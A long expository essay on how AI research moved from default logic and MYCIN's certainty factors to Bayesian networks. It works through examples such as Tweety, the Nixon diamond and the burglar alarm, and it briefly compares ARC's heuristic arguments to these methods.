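# The shift in AI from default logic to Bayesian networks, and what it suggests about heuristic arguments

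## The problem of reasoning from incomplete knowledge

A program that diagnoses patients, plans a route or answers questions almost never has all the facts that bear on its answer. It has to answer anyway, and a new fact may later show that the answer was wrong. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagreed for decades about how to build this kind of reasoning into a machine. Some worked on logics with default rules, which permit a conclusion as long as nothing known contradicts it. Others worked with probability, and from the 1980s on with Bayesian networks, which use a graph to record how facts depend directly on one another. By the mid-1990s Bayesian networks had become the usual tool for uncertain reasoning.

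The standard example in this literature is a bird called Tweety. Someone tells a program that Tweety is a bird and asks whether Tweety can fly. Most birds fly, and the program has no other information about this one, so the sensible answer is "yes". If the program then learns that Tweety is a penguin, the sensible answer becomes "no". Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990) pointed out in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* that the new information gives no reason to doubt the initial beliefs. Tweety is still a bird and most birds still fly, so the program has to withdraw only its conclusion that Tweety can fly.

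### Why classical logic cannot take a conclusion back

Classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, has no good way to do this. Suppose the program starts from "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird". It can prove that Tweety flies. If we then add "no penguin flies" and "Tweety is a penguin", the program can prove that Tweety does not fly, but the old proof is still valid because both of its premises are still there. The premises now contradict each other, and in classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence, including those that have nothing to do with birds.

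The property behind this is called monotonicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) defines it as the property that whatever follows from a set of premises Σ also follows from Σ together with any further premises Σ′. It holds for proofs because adding premises doesn't remove any that a proof uses. In nonmonotonic reasoning, which lacks this property, a new premise can force the withdrawal of an earlier conclusion.

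Writing the exception into the rule, as in "all birds that are not penguins fly", does not solve the problem. The program would then have to prove that Tweety is not a penguin before it could conclude that Tweety flies, and it has not been given that fact. The rule would also need exceptions for ostriches, kiwis and birds with broken wings. John McCarthy, who coined the name "artificial intelligence", and Patrick Hayes described the same problem using the example of a telephone call. If you look up someone's number and dial it, you will normally get to talk to them. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, listed seven ways this could fail, including a page torn out of the phone book and a sudden illness at the other end, and remarked that one could think of as many more as one wished.

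Marvin Minsky doubted that logic was the right foundation for AI, and one of his objections was that it is monotonic. "Each added axiom means more theorems, none can disappear," he wrote in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (Minsky, 1974). His example was crossing a road. You can tell a program not to cross if a car is coming, but you cannot make it wait for a proof that no car is coming, because there is usually no such proof. *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Sandewall, 2008), a history by a participant, places this objection at the centre of a dispute that ran from about 1970 to 1975. That dispute led to the search for nonmonotonic logics.

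### What probability offers

Probability theory deals with Tweety quite differently. Imagine an aviary of 1,000 birds. Forty are penguins, none of which fly. Of the other 960, 940 fly and 20 do not. Picking a bird at random gives these probabilities:

| | Flies | Does not fly |
|---|---|---|
| Penguin | 0 | 0.04 |
| Not a penguin | 0.94 | 0.02 |

A table like this is a joint distribution. It assigns a probability to every combination of values the variables can take, and the entries sum to 1. Any probability involving these variables can be calculated from the table. For example, the probability that a bird flies is the sum of the entries in which it flies, 0 + 0.94 = 0.94.

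The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability of A among the cases where B holds, or P(A and B) / P(B). For a penguin, the probability of flying is 0 / 0.04 = 0. So the program can hold that Tweety very probably flies, learn that Tweety is a penguin, and then hold that Tweety does not fly, without changing the table. The new fact only narrows which entries the program uses. The rules of probability don't require P(A | B and C) to be close to P(A | B), so the difficulty that defeats classical logic does not arise.

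A reasoner who gives a probability of 0.94 to Tweety flying still needs a rule for deciding whether to assume it. The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed a simple one in the late 1980s. In his *Probabilistic Inference and Non-Monotonic Inference*, a reasoner accepts a sentence while the evidence keeps its probability above a threshold, and deletes it when new evidence lowers the probability below that threshold. Under this rule, a reasoner can accept sentences that are probably not all true. With a threshold of 0.9, the reasoner accepts of each bird in a random group of twenty from the aviary that it can fly, even though at least one of them probably cannot. Kyburg accepted this result, and argued that people who work with measurements live with this sort of inconsistency all the time.

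Bayes' rule turns a conditional probability around. It gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose you learn only that some bird in the aviary cannot fly. Penguins never fly, so P(E | H) is 1. Penguins make up 4 percent of the birds, and flightless birds make up 6 percent. The probability that the bird is a penguin therefore rises from 4 percent to 1 × 0.04 / 0.06, or about 67 percent. Medical diagnosis has this form, since doctors know something about how often a disease produces a symptom and want to know how likely the disease is given the symptom.

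Two events are independent when learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen is then the product of their probabilities. If a keeper puts a blue ring on every fourth bird, regardless of its kind, we can calculate the probability that a bird has a ring and flies as 0.25 × 0.94 = 0.235, without counting the ringed birds that fly.

Most things worth reasoning about are not independent, but many are conditionally independent. A and B are independent given C if, once C is known, learning B does not change the probability of A. Suppose 10 percent of a clinic's patients have a certain disease. Of those with the disease, 80 percent have a fever and 80 percent have a cough. Of those without it, 10 percent have a fever and 10 percent have a cough. Within each group the two symptoms are independent, so once you know whether a patient has the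 disease, a fever gives no further information about the cough. Over all patients, 17 percent have a cough, but among those with a fever 43 percent do, because a fever makes the disease more likely and the disease makes a cough more likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the disease is 47 percent for a patient with a fever and 88 percent for a patient with both symptoms.

### The objection that kept probability out

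All this mathematics was old when AI began. Yet David Heckerman, who later helped bring probability into the field, was told flatly by his teachers at Stanford that it was a poor measure of uncertainty. He had come from physics in the early 1980s, and he recalls in *Heckerthoughts* (2023) that this surprised him. The argument he heard most often was about size.

The aviary table has two yes-or-no variables and four entries. Each further variable doubles the table, so n variables need 2^n entries. The entries sum to 1, so the last one follows from the others, and someone has to supply the remaining 2^n − 1. For ten variables that is 1,023 numbers. For thirty, a modest number of symptoms and diseases, it is about 1.07 billion. An expert who produced one number per second, day and night, would need 34 years. By Heckerman's account, critics thought the approach was hopeless for more than about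 a dozen variables. Computation was also a problem, because the plain method answers a single question by adding up a large part of the table.

Assuming conditional independence greatly shrinks the table. If 29 symptoms are independent of one another given whether a patient has the disease, we need only 1 + 2 × 29 = 59 numbers. These are the frequency of the disease and the frequency of each symptom in people with and without it. Researchers built diagnostic programs on roughly this plan from 1961 on, and Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, reports that most did well in evaluations. Several gave more accurate diagnoses than experienced physicians.

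The independence assumption is often false, and it does more harm as the number of symptoms grows. Suppose the symptoms in the clinic above are fever and chills, instead of fever and a cough, and that chills occur in exactly those patients who have a fever. The chills then add no information, so the right probability of disease for a patient with both is still 47 percent. A program that treats the two as independent given the disease counts the same evidence twice and arrives at 88 percent. Real symptoms seldom overlap so completely, but a large program has many partial overlaps, and the errors can accumulate. Heckerman cites a group that found in 1978 that their program's accuracy fell significantly as they added features. They traced the loss to violations of the independence assumption.

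Researchers in the early 1970s saw two ways to use probability, one that relied on an assumption they knew was false and another that required a table nobody could fill in. Most gave up on both. Few looked for a middle option in which the expert asserts only the independences that actually hold. That is odd in hindsight, but no convenient notation for stating those independences was in general use in AI.

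McCarthy and Hayes had objected earlier, on different grounds. They wrote only a few sentences about probability and did not count table entries. They agreed that a reasoning program would eventually need to handle statements about the probabilities of events, but they opposed attaching a probability to every sentence in the program's store of knowledge. They gave two reasons.

The first concerned sentences with quantifiers, words like "all" and "some". McCarthy and Hayes did not see how to assign such sentences probabilities that match how strongly people believe them. They gave no example, but suppose each raven has a 99.9 percent chance of being black, independently of the rest. The chance that 10,000 ravens are all black is then about 1 in 22,000, and few people who believe that ravens are black would put the chance that low.

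The second reason is the one people remember. "The information necessary to assign numerical probabilities is not ordinarily available," they wrote, so a formalism that required such numbers would be "epistemologically inadequate". They called a representation epistemologically adequate if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have. Describing a gas by the position and velocity of every molecule fails this test, even if the description is true, because nobody has those facts. Assigning a numerical probability to each sentence would fail for the same reason, even with only three variables.

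Instead of using numbers, McCarthy and Hayes sketched a rule that a program may mark something as probable if it is normally the case and is consistent with everything else the program has stored. They warned that these ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless". Default rules grew out of proposals like this.

Kyburg thought the objection about missing numbers was weak, since rough probabilities will often do and people frequently have enough information for those. He also noted that logicians had published schemes for giving probabilities to quantified sentences in the mid-1960s, before McCarthy and Hayes wrote. Heckerman describes a way to get a probability from someone who claims not to have one. A questioner asks whether they think it more likely that a patient has the disease or that a wheel of fortune will stop in its shaded part, then enlarges or shrinks the shaded part until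 they can't choose. The shaded fraction is their probability. This seems a fair answer for one number, or for fifty-nine, but it doesn't work for a billion. The complaint of 1969 got most of its practical force from the size of the table.

Another option is to compute bounds without filling in the missing probabilities. Linda van der Gaag's *Computing Probability Intervals Under Independency Constraints* does this by treating the known probabilities and independences as constraints on the unknown table. She was writing around 1990, when by her account many AI researchers still believed that probability theory was useless without a complete joint distribution. The clinic shows why the independences matter so much. If all you know is that 17 percent of patients have a fever and 17 percent have a cough, the share with both could be anything from 0 to 17 percent. Assuming that the symptoms are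 independent narrows this to a single figure, 2.9 percent, but the true figure is 7.3 percent.

Kyburg conjectured that the "enormously influential" article by McCarthy and Hayes had slowed work on probabilistic inference. The article can explain only part of the slowdown. In medicine, at least, researchers tried probability first and dropped it when their programs grew too complex for the independence assumption.

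The old dispute is worth reopening because a current proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, also assumes independence by default. Since 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation, has been developing what it calls heuristic arguments: proof-like but revisable arguments for an estimate of a mathematical quantity, such as the average output of a neural network. Where no argument relates two quantities, the estimate treats them as independent, much as one might multiply 17 percent by 17 percent in the clinic. A later argument can overturn the result, just as new information could overturn a conclusion drawn from the logicians' default rules. But ARC's method produces a number, and it relies on the same independence assumption that the early diagnostic programs made too freely.

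## Certainty factors and hidden independence assumptions, 1975–1986

In the mid-1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating blood infections and later meningitis. Doctors supplied its knowledge as hedged rules, in which a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* (1984), a chapter of the group's book about the project, reports that they first planned to attach probabilities to the rules and combine them by Bayes' rule. Edward Shortliffe, who wrote his thesis on MYCIN, and Bruce Buchanan abandoned that plan and in 1975 published a substitute, the certainty factor, which became the standard treatment of uncertainty in rule-based programs. Certainty factors were supposed to avoid the false independence assumptions of earlier diagnostic programs.

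### How MYCIN combined its rules

A certainty factor is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how much the evidence in a rule changes belief in the rule's conclusion. Evidence with a factor of 1 proves the conclusion, evidence with a factor of −1 disproves it, and evidence with a factor of 0 has no bearing on it. The factor measures a change in belief, so it is not the probability of the conclusion.

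MYCIN multiplied certainty factors along a chain of rules. If a finding supports an intermediate conclusion with factor 0.8, and that conclusion supports a disease with factor 0.5, the finding supports the disease with factor 0.4. When a rule had several conditions, MYCIN used the lowest of their factors. Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, gives the example of a rule that infers a heart attack, with factor 0.9, from chest pain and shortness of breath. The patient's grimace supports chest pain at 0.7, and a hand clutching the throat supports shortness of breath at 0.9. The lower of these is 0.7, so the factor for a heart attack is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

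When two rules with positive factors a and b supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them as

a + b(1 − a)

Two rules with certainty factors of 0.6 each combine to give 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84. The second rule closes 60 percent of the gap between 0.6 and certainty. A third such rule would bring the total to 0.936. The order of the rules does not affect the total, which never exceeds 1.

The first version of MYCIN handled conflicting evidence by subtracting the total against a conclusion from the total for it. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the total in favor to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199, just below the 0.2 at which MYCIN disregarded a conclusion. From about 1977, the program divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller total, which gives more than 0.99 in this example.

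Certainty factors were attractive because a doctor could write a rule, put one number on it and add it to the program without looking at the other rules. MYCIN eventually had about 500 rules. A joint distribution over the same facts would have been impractically large.

### Counting one source twice

Suppose the two rules with factors of 0.6 rest on the same source. Heckerman's article borrows an example about the Chernobyl disaster, in which radio, television and newspapers all report that thousands have died. Three separate reports would be strong evidence, but if all three repeat one telephone interview, they are worth no more than the interview. MYCIN's formula doesn't take into account where the evidence came from. With a factor of 0.6 for each report, it gives 0.936 for the three reports whether or not they share a source. For two reports it gives 0.84, even if the second is a word-for-word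 copy of the first and the right answer is therefore 0.6.

The group knew of the problem early. Shortliffe's thesis told rule writers to put dependent pieces of evidence into a single rule. In a memo of March 1976, reprinted in the group's book, William Clancey, then a student on the project, showed how demanding this instruction was. He wrote three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast of a 20 percent chance of rain supports rain at 0.1, a cloudy sky supports it at 0.1, and summer counts against it at −0.9. MYCIN's formula, which at that time still subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it, combined them into −0.71. Clancey's own judgement from the same facts was 0.5, because clouds and such a forecast are much stronger evidence of rain in summer, when he expected neither.

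He concluded that a set of rules is safe only if the formula gives the right answer for every combination of them that can occur together. Ten rules about one conclusion have up to 1,013 combinations of two or more to check. This exponential growth had put people off probability, and the certainty factors had only hidden it. Clancey admitted that he had read Shortliffe's discussion of the requirement several times over the previous year without appreciating it.

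### Numbers on rules and numbers on states of the world

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop Bayesian networks, later classed MYCIN as an extensional system. His 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* distinguished extensional systems from intensional ones. An extensional system treats uncertainty as a graded truth value. It attaches numbers to rules and statements, and computes the number for a compound statement from the numbers of its parts. An intensional system attaches numbers to states of the world, and the number for any statement follows from the states in which it is true.

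The aviary table in the previous section is intensional. It gives a probability of 0 that a bird is a penguin and flies, in an aviary where 4 percent of the birds are penguins and 94 percent fly. An extensional system has to calculate that probability from 0.04 and 0.94 alone. Taking the smaller number, as MYCIN did with its factors, gives 0.04. No other formula would do better in general, because the two totals don't determine how many penguins fly. An aviary in which all forty penguins flew could have the same totals, and there 0.04 would be correct.

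Pearl considered extensional systems convenient because their rules work locally. Once a program establishes the "if" part of a rule, it can apply the rule without searching the rest of its knowledge for something that might interfere. Rules in ordinary logic permit this. If two lines are parallel, they do not meet, regardless of how we found out that they are parallel (Pearl calls this detachment) and regardless of what else we know (locality).

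Heckerman uses a story about a burglar alarm to show how chaining uncertain rules can go wrong. Two neighbours call Mr. Holmes to say that his alarm is ringing. Their calls support "alarm" with certainty factors of 0.5 and 0.9, which combine to 0.95. A rule from "alarm" to "burglary" with factor 0.99 turns this into 0.94, which is reasonable. Holmes then recalls that an earthquake can set off the alarm, and he hears on the radio that there has been one. The rules from the newscast to an earthquake (0.9998), from an earthquake to the alarm (0.95) and from the alarm to a burglary (0.99) also multiply to 0.94. A program in the style of MYCIN would therefore treat news of an earthquake as strong evidence of a burglary. The news should instead make a burglary less likely, because the earthquake explains the ringing.

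An added rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary would be wrong on a day when nobody had called about the alarm, because the earthquake would then have no bearing on whether there was a burglary. Pearl traced the problem to the direction of inference. Belief in the alarm should raise belief in a burglary when it comes from an effect of the alarm, such as a phone call, but not when it comes from another cause, such as an earthquake.

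An intensional system avoids these errors because a conditional probability justifies much less than a rule does. If P(burglary | alarm) is 0.9, that is the right degree of belief for someone who knows about the alarm and nothing else relevant. Given an earthquake as well, the system needs P(burglary | alarm and earthquake), which may be quite different. Accounting for all the relevant evidence keeps the system sound but makes computation awkward, since every further fact may matter until it is shown to be irrelevant.

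### When certainty factors agree with probability

Heckerman worked out the conditions under which certainty factors might still be a decent approximation to probability. Shortliffe and Buchanan had originally defined a positive factor as the share of the distance from the prior probability to 1 that the evidence closes, and a negative one as the share of the distance to 0. Heckerman's workshop paper *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985, published in a book in 1986) showed that under this definition the final probability depends on the order of the evidence. For example, if the prior probability is 0.4, evidence with a factor of 0.7 raises it to 0.82, and evidence with a factor of −0.5 then halves it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

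He therefore dropped the definition and kept the properties its inventors had wanted. The order of evidence should not matter, for example, and the effect of a rule should not depend on what other evidence is already known. He proved that any numbers with these properties are a rescaling of the likelihood ratio

λ = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

which says how many times more probable the evidence E is if the hypothesis H is true than if it is false. One such rescaling reproduces MYCIN's formula for combining rules exactly. For supporting evidence, the factor is 1 − 1/λ.

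A factor of 0.6 thus corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.5. If two independent pieces of evidence each have this factor, their ratios multiply to 6.25, which gives a combined factor of 1 − 1/6.25 = 0.84. In the clinic of the previous section, fever and cough are each eight times as common in patients with the disease, so each has a factor of 0.875. Together they have a factor of 0.984, or a ratio of 64, which raises a probability of 10 percent to the same 88 percent that Bayes' rule gave. MYCIN's formula also gives 0.984 for fever and chills, but the factor should stay at 0.875 because the two always occur together in that clinic.

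Certainty factors agree with probability only under two conditions. First, all evidence that bears directly on a hypothesis must be conditionally independent, both given that the hypothesis is true and given that it is false. Second, the inference network, the diagram of which statements are evidence for which, must be a tree, so that no finding is connected to a hypothesis by two routes. MYCIN's network was not a tree, and Heckerman wrote that the model's assumptions are "rarely true in practical applications".

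The first condition severely limits what evidence can show when there are three or more possible causes. Suppose exactly one of three organisms, A, B or C, is causing an infection, and a stain test is independent of all other evidence given that the organism is not C. If some other finding rules out B, "not C" means A. If a different finding rules out A, "not C" means B. The stain result must therefore have the same probability under A as under B, so it cannot distinguish them. Heckerman concluded that certainty factors cannot properly handle three or more mutually exclusive hypotheses, yet MYCIN's main task was to identify an organism. Certainty factors were meant to avoid the unrealistic assumption in older diagnostic programs that evidence is independent given each disease, but MYCIN's formula requires independence given the absence of each disease as well.

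Chaining had a separate flaw, because multiplying factors ignores what follows if the intermediate statement is false. Heckerman imagined one rule in which liking solo backpacking is evidence against being an extrovert, and another in which being an extrovert is evidence for doing social work. Given only that someone likes solo backpacking, MYCIN would leave the degree of belief that they do social work unchanged, but it should fall if introverts are less likely to do social work. He thought a second number on each rule would fix this, and he later described MYCIN's version as a close approximation to the laws of probability.

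MYCIN's independence assumption was hidden in the arithmetic for combining certainty factors, so a doctor who gave a rule a certainty factor of 0.6 had no reason to suspect the assumption was there. ARC's heuristic arguments at least start from an openly stated independence assumption, which people can dispute.

### MYCIN against the physicians

Even so, MYCIN gave good advice. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested it on ten difficult meningitis cases, which a physician unfamiliar with the program's methods had picked from a county hospital's records. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed for every patient, using the same written summaries as MYCIN. The comparison also included the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then judged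 all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where a treatable infection went uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
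| Average of the five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The trial shows that MYCIN performed at the specialists' level, but its lead over the best of them was two ratings out of 80, too small to show that it was better than all of them. Yu and colleagues credited its detailed, current medical knowledge and the fact that it never overlooked a rare disease, but did not credit the certainty factors.

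An experiment in the same year suggests that the exact values of the factors had little effect on the recommended treatment. Clancey and Gregory Cooper reran the ten cases after rounding every factor to a coarser scale. When positive factors could only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the treatment in none. When they could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three.

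The group's explanation was that MYCIN's chains of rules were short and a single rule usually decided a conclusion, so the program seldom used the faulty formula except on a few key questions. MYCIN also only had to list the most likely organisms rather than identify the right one, and one drug often covers several of them. The same arithmetic might have done badly in a field that required a single best diagnosis, or in one with long chains of rules and much overlapping evidence.

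Clancey and Cooper varied only the numbers on the rules, not the formula, so they did not test double counting directly. Counting a 0.6 twice adds 0.24, about as much as the largest rounding error in their coarsest trial. But double counting always exaggerates the strength of the evidence, whereas rounding errors can go either way, so I don't think the experiment shows that the formula was harmless.

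### Cheeseman's defence of probability

MYCIN's record made it hard to argue for probability on practical grounds, and the old objections about data and computation still stood. Simon Parsons, looking back in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, writes that people who thought probability adequate for uncertain reasoning got a "somewhat frosty reception" in AI. In 1985 some of them started a conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, because they felt the rest of the field was not giving them a fair hearing.

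Peter Cheeseman, of the research institute SRI International, made their case most bluntly that year at the field's main international conference. His paper *In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) argued that the many rival schemes for handling uncertainty were unnecessary and that "probability is all that is needed". Most of the paper dealt with the reasons others had given for rejecting probability, many of which he thought came from taking a probability to be a frequency. On that view it makes little sense to ask how probable it is that this patient has meningitis, since the patient either has it or doesn't. The question makes sense if a probability measures how strongly someone should believe a statement given what they know. In a companion paper, *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* (Cheeseman, 1985), he made a similar argument against fuzzy logic, which allows statements to be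 partly true. He held that fuzzy logic seemed to fill a gap that only the frequency view had created.

Heckerman's result supports Cheeseman on certainty factors, since the consistent part of MYCIN's arithmetic was probability in another notation. Shortliffe, who had helped to invent the scheme, later accepted much of this. His paper with Heckerman, *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, set out the scheme's limits and recommended Bayesian networks, then also called belief networks, as a promising replacement. But a proof that probability is sufficient does not supply the missing numbers, and in 1985 few people in AI had seen a practical way to manage with fewer.

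Cheeseman argued that default logic, the non-numerical approach that logicians had been developing since 1980, is also easier to understand in terms of probability.

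## Default logic and its relatives, from 1980

Default logic grew out of assumptions that AI programs were already making. Raymond Reiter of the University of British Columbia collected examples in a 1978 survey, *On Reasoning by Default*. A travel program assumed that a customer's home town was Palo Alto unless it could work out a different one. An airline timetable lists only the flights that exist, so anyone who finds no direct flight from Vancouver to Moscow concludes that there isn't one. Reiter saw the same pattern in all of them, "in the absence of any information to the contrary, assume", and wanted to give it an exact meaning.

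*A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) circulated as a technical report before it appeared in a 1980 special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sandewall, that issue established nonmonotonic reasoning as a separate research topic.

### Rules, theories and extensions

A default rule in Reiter's system has three parts:

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

A reasoner may believe the conclusion if they believe the prerequisite and nothing they believe contradicts the justification. The justification needs no evidence in its favour. The rule that birds normally fly is

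Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

In words, if x is a bird, and x flying is consistent with everything else the reasoner believes, the reasoner concludes that x flies. A default theory consists of a set W of facts the reasoner is certain of and a set D of default rules.

The hard part is to say which beliefs such a theory supports. Reiter's answer was the extension, a set of beliefs that the theory permits a reasoner to hold together. Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues (2008), in *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Default Logic*, restate his test for whether a proposed set E is an extension. It builds a set in stages:

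E₀ = W

Eᵢ₊₁ = everything that follows logically from Eᵢ, plus the conclusion of every rule whose prerequisite is in Eᵢ and whose justification does not contradict E

E is an extension if the stages together contain exactly the sentences in E. Mathematicians call such a set a fixed point, because the construction takes E as input and returns E.

Every extension consists of what follows from the facts plus the conclusions of some of the rules, so with one rule and one bird, there are only two candidates to test. In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007) work through a theory of this form about a professor who normally teaches, using the same steps as for Tweety.

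Suppose the only fact is that Tweety is a bird. The first candidate contains this fact and its consequences. Nothing in it contradicts "Tweety flies", so the rule applies and the construction adds that Tweety flies. The candidate fails because the result differs from it. If the candidate also includes "Tweety flies", the construction returns it unchanged. This second candidate is the theory's only extension, so the program concludes that Tweety flies.

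If we now add the facts that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, the candidate in which Tweety flies becomes contradictory. It therefore implies every sentence, including "Tweety does not fly", which blocks the rule. The construction then returns only the facts and their consequences, so this candidate fails. The facts alone now pass, because they imply that Tweety does not fly, which also blocks the rule. The program thus withdraws its conclusion without anyone having to edit the rule about birds.

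### Two extensions, or none

Reiter checks a justification against the finished set while still building that set, which looks circular. A case with conflicting rules shows why he did it. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not. In *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning* (1980), Reiter and Criscuolo asked what to believe about John, who is both a Quaker and a Republican. Later versions, such as the one in Leora Morgenstern's *Nonmonotonic Logics*, use Richard Nixon. The example is called the Nixon diamond, after a diagram with Nixon at the bottom, Quakers and Republicans at the sides, and pacifists at the top.

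Suppose a program checked each justification only against the beliefs it had collected so far. At the start it has no belief about whether Nixon is a pacifist, so both rules apply and it ends up with a contradiction. It could apply the rules one at a time, but then its view of Nixon would depend on which rule it tried first. Checking against the finished set makes the order irrelevant. There are four candidates:

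| Beliefs added to the facts | Rules that apply | What the construction adds | Extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both | Pacifist and not pacifist | No |
| Pacifist | Quaker rule | Pacifist | Yes |
| Not pacifist | Republican rule | Not pacifist | Yes |
| Both | Neither | Nothing | No |

In 1978 Reiter called theories whose conclusions depend on the order of derivation "clearly unacceptable", and demanded that a theory have one set of conclusions. Sandewall had pointed out the problem at a workshop in 1971, using a similar pair of rules, and had suggested ranking the rules by priority. By 1980, however, Reiter considered each extension an acceptable set of beliefs about the world.

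The stages also keep unsupported beliefs out of an extension. Brewka and colleagues show that such beliefs can get in under a simpler definition, which counts any set as an extension if it contains the facts, is closed under logic and the rules, and has no smaller subset that does the same. For example, a theory might have no facts and a single rule: if nothing contradicts the shop being open, conclude that Anna has gone shopping. The belief that the shop is closed, together with its logical consequences, meets this definition because it prevents the rule from applying. But the theory gives no reason to believe that the shop is closed. Reiter's construction rejects this set because no stage adds that belief.

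Some theories have no extension at all. The shortest example is a rule with no prerequisite:

: p / not p

The default rule "if nothing contradicts p, conclude not p" leaves a theory with no acceptable set of conclusions when nothing else in the theory supports "not p". If a candidate set does not contain "not p", the rule applies and adds it, so the set fails. If the set does contain "not p", the rule cannot apply and nothing supports "not p", so the set also fails. Drivers reason like this when they expect a back road to be jammed because everyone will assume it is clear.

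Reiter proved that a normal default theory, one in which the justification of every rule is the same as its conclusion, always has at least one extension. The rules about birds, Quakers and Republicans all have this form. The proof is easiest to see with finitely many rules. Starting from consistent facts, you can build an extension by repeatedly adding the conclusion of an unused rule whose prerequisite you believe and whose conclusion is consistent with your beliefs, until no such rule is left. The final set is consistent and contains the conclusion of every rule you used, so it cannot contradict the justification of any of them. Every unused rule either has a prerequisite that is not in the set or has a conclusion that the set contradicts. The final set is therefore an extension. Using the rules in a different order may lead to a different extension.

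Reiter wrote that he knew of no naturally occurring default that could not take the normal form. Within a year, he and Criscuolo qualified this claim, because normal rules that are sensible on their own can lead to wrong conclusions together. They proposed repairs that used non-normal rules, and so lost the guarantee that normal rules provide.

When a theory has several extensions, a credulous reasoner accepts a sentence if at least one extension contains it, while a sceptical reasoner accepts it only if every extension does. A credulous reasoner can conclude that Nixon is a pacifist or that he is not, but cannot hold both conclusions in one set of beliefs. A sceptical reasoner concludes neither, which agrees with Reiter and Criscuolo's intuition about John. The choice also depends on the task. Brewka and colleagues note that in planning or diagnosis, each extension may represent a different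 solution, and the user wants to see them individually. If twenty people are each both Quaker and Republican, though, the same two rules produce 2^20 extensions, or just over a million.

Probability would not settle Nixon's case from the same information either. If 90 percent of Quakers and 10 percent of Republicans are pacifists, the share among people who are both could be anything from 0 to 100 percent if that group is small enough. A probabilistic program needs that share or an assumption that supplies it. I think default logic does rather well here, since it exposes the conflict, which MYCIN would have hidden in a formula.

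### Three relatives

Reiter expressed defaults as rules of inference. Others changed the language of the logic or its semantics (the account of what makes a sentence true).

John McCarthy's circumscription, which he first published in 1977, minimizes the set of things that have a given property. His example was the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in one boat. A solver has to assume that there is no bridge and no hole in the boat, because the puzzle mentions neither. Sandewall quotes McCarthy as writing that when we know some objects of a class and some ways to generate more, "we jump to the conclusion that this gives all the objects in the ...". For birds, the theory would contain an ordinary sentence, "every bird that is not abnormal flies", and the fact that penguins are abnormal. Circumscription then considers only those ways the world could be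 in which as few things as possible are abnormal. Nothing in the theory requires Tweety to be abnormal, so Tweety flies. In Nixon's case there are two ways to minimize abnormality, by making him an abnormal Quaker or an abnormal Republican. Circumscription is sceptical, because it is defined to accept only what holds in both.

Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle, then at MIT, came to the subject from software. Doyle's truth maintenance system recorded the reasons for each belief, including reasons of the form "we do not believe such and such", so that a program could find and undo only the beliefs that relied on a wrong assumption. Reiter had described a travel program that needs this ability because it plans a whole trip from Palo Alto and is then told that the customer will start from Los Angeles. McDermott and Doyle's nonmonotonic logic, published in 1980, adds to ordinary logic an operator M,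 meaning "it is consistent that". The rule about birds becomes the sentence "if x is a bird and M(x flies), then x flies". The logic assumes M(p) for every sentence p whose negation it cannot derive. As in Reiter's system, "cannot derive" refers to the finished set of beliefs, so a theory can again have several such sets or none. One weakness was that M had too little connection to the facts, so a set of beliefs could contain both "it is consistent that Tweety flies" and "Tweety does not fly" without contradiction.

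Robert Moore's autoepistemic logic, from the mid-1980s, removes that weakness by treating a default as a statement about the reasoner's own beliefs. Its operator L means "I believe that". The rule becomes "if I believe that x is a bird, and I do not believe that x cannot fly, then x flies". The logic assumes perfect introspection, so the reasoner believes L(p) for every p they believe and ¬L(p) for every p they don't. This suits defaults that rest on what someone would know. *Defaults* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) gives the example of an older brother: if you had one you would know it, so if you don't believe you have one, you can conclude that you don't. However, autoepistemic logic allows beliefs that support themselves. Given only the premise "if I believe the shop is open, it is open", a reasoner may believe that the shop is open or not believe it, and the logic permits either. Reiter's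 construction excludes such beliefs because the corresponding rule has its own conclusion as a prerequisite.

### The case for doing without numbers

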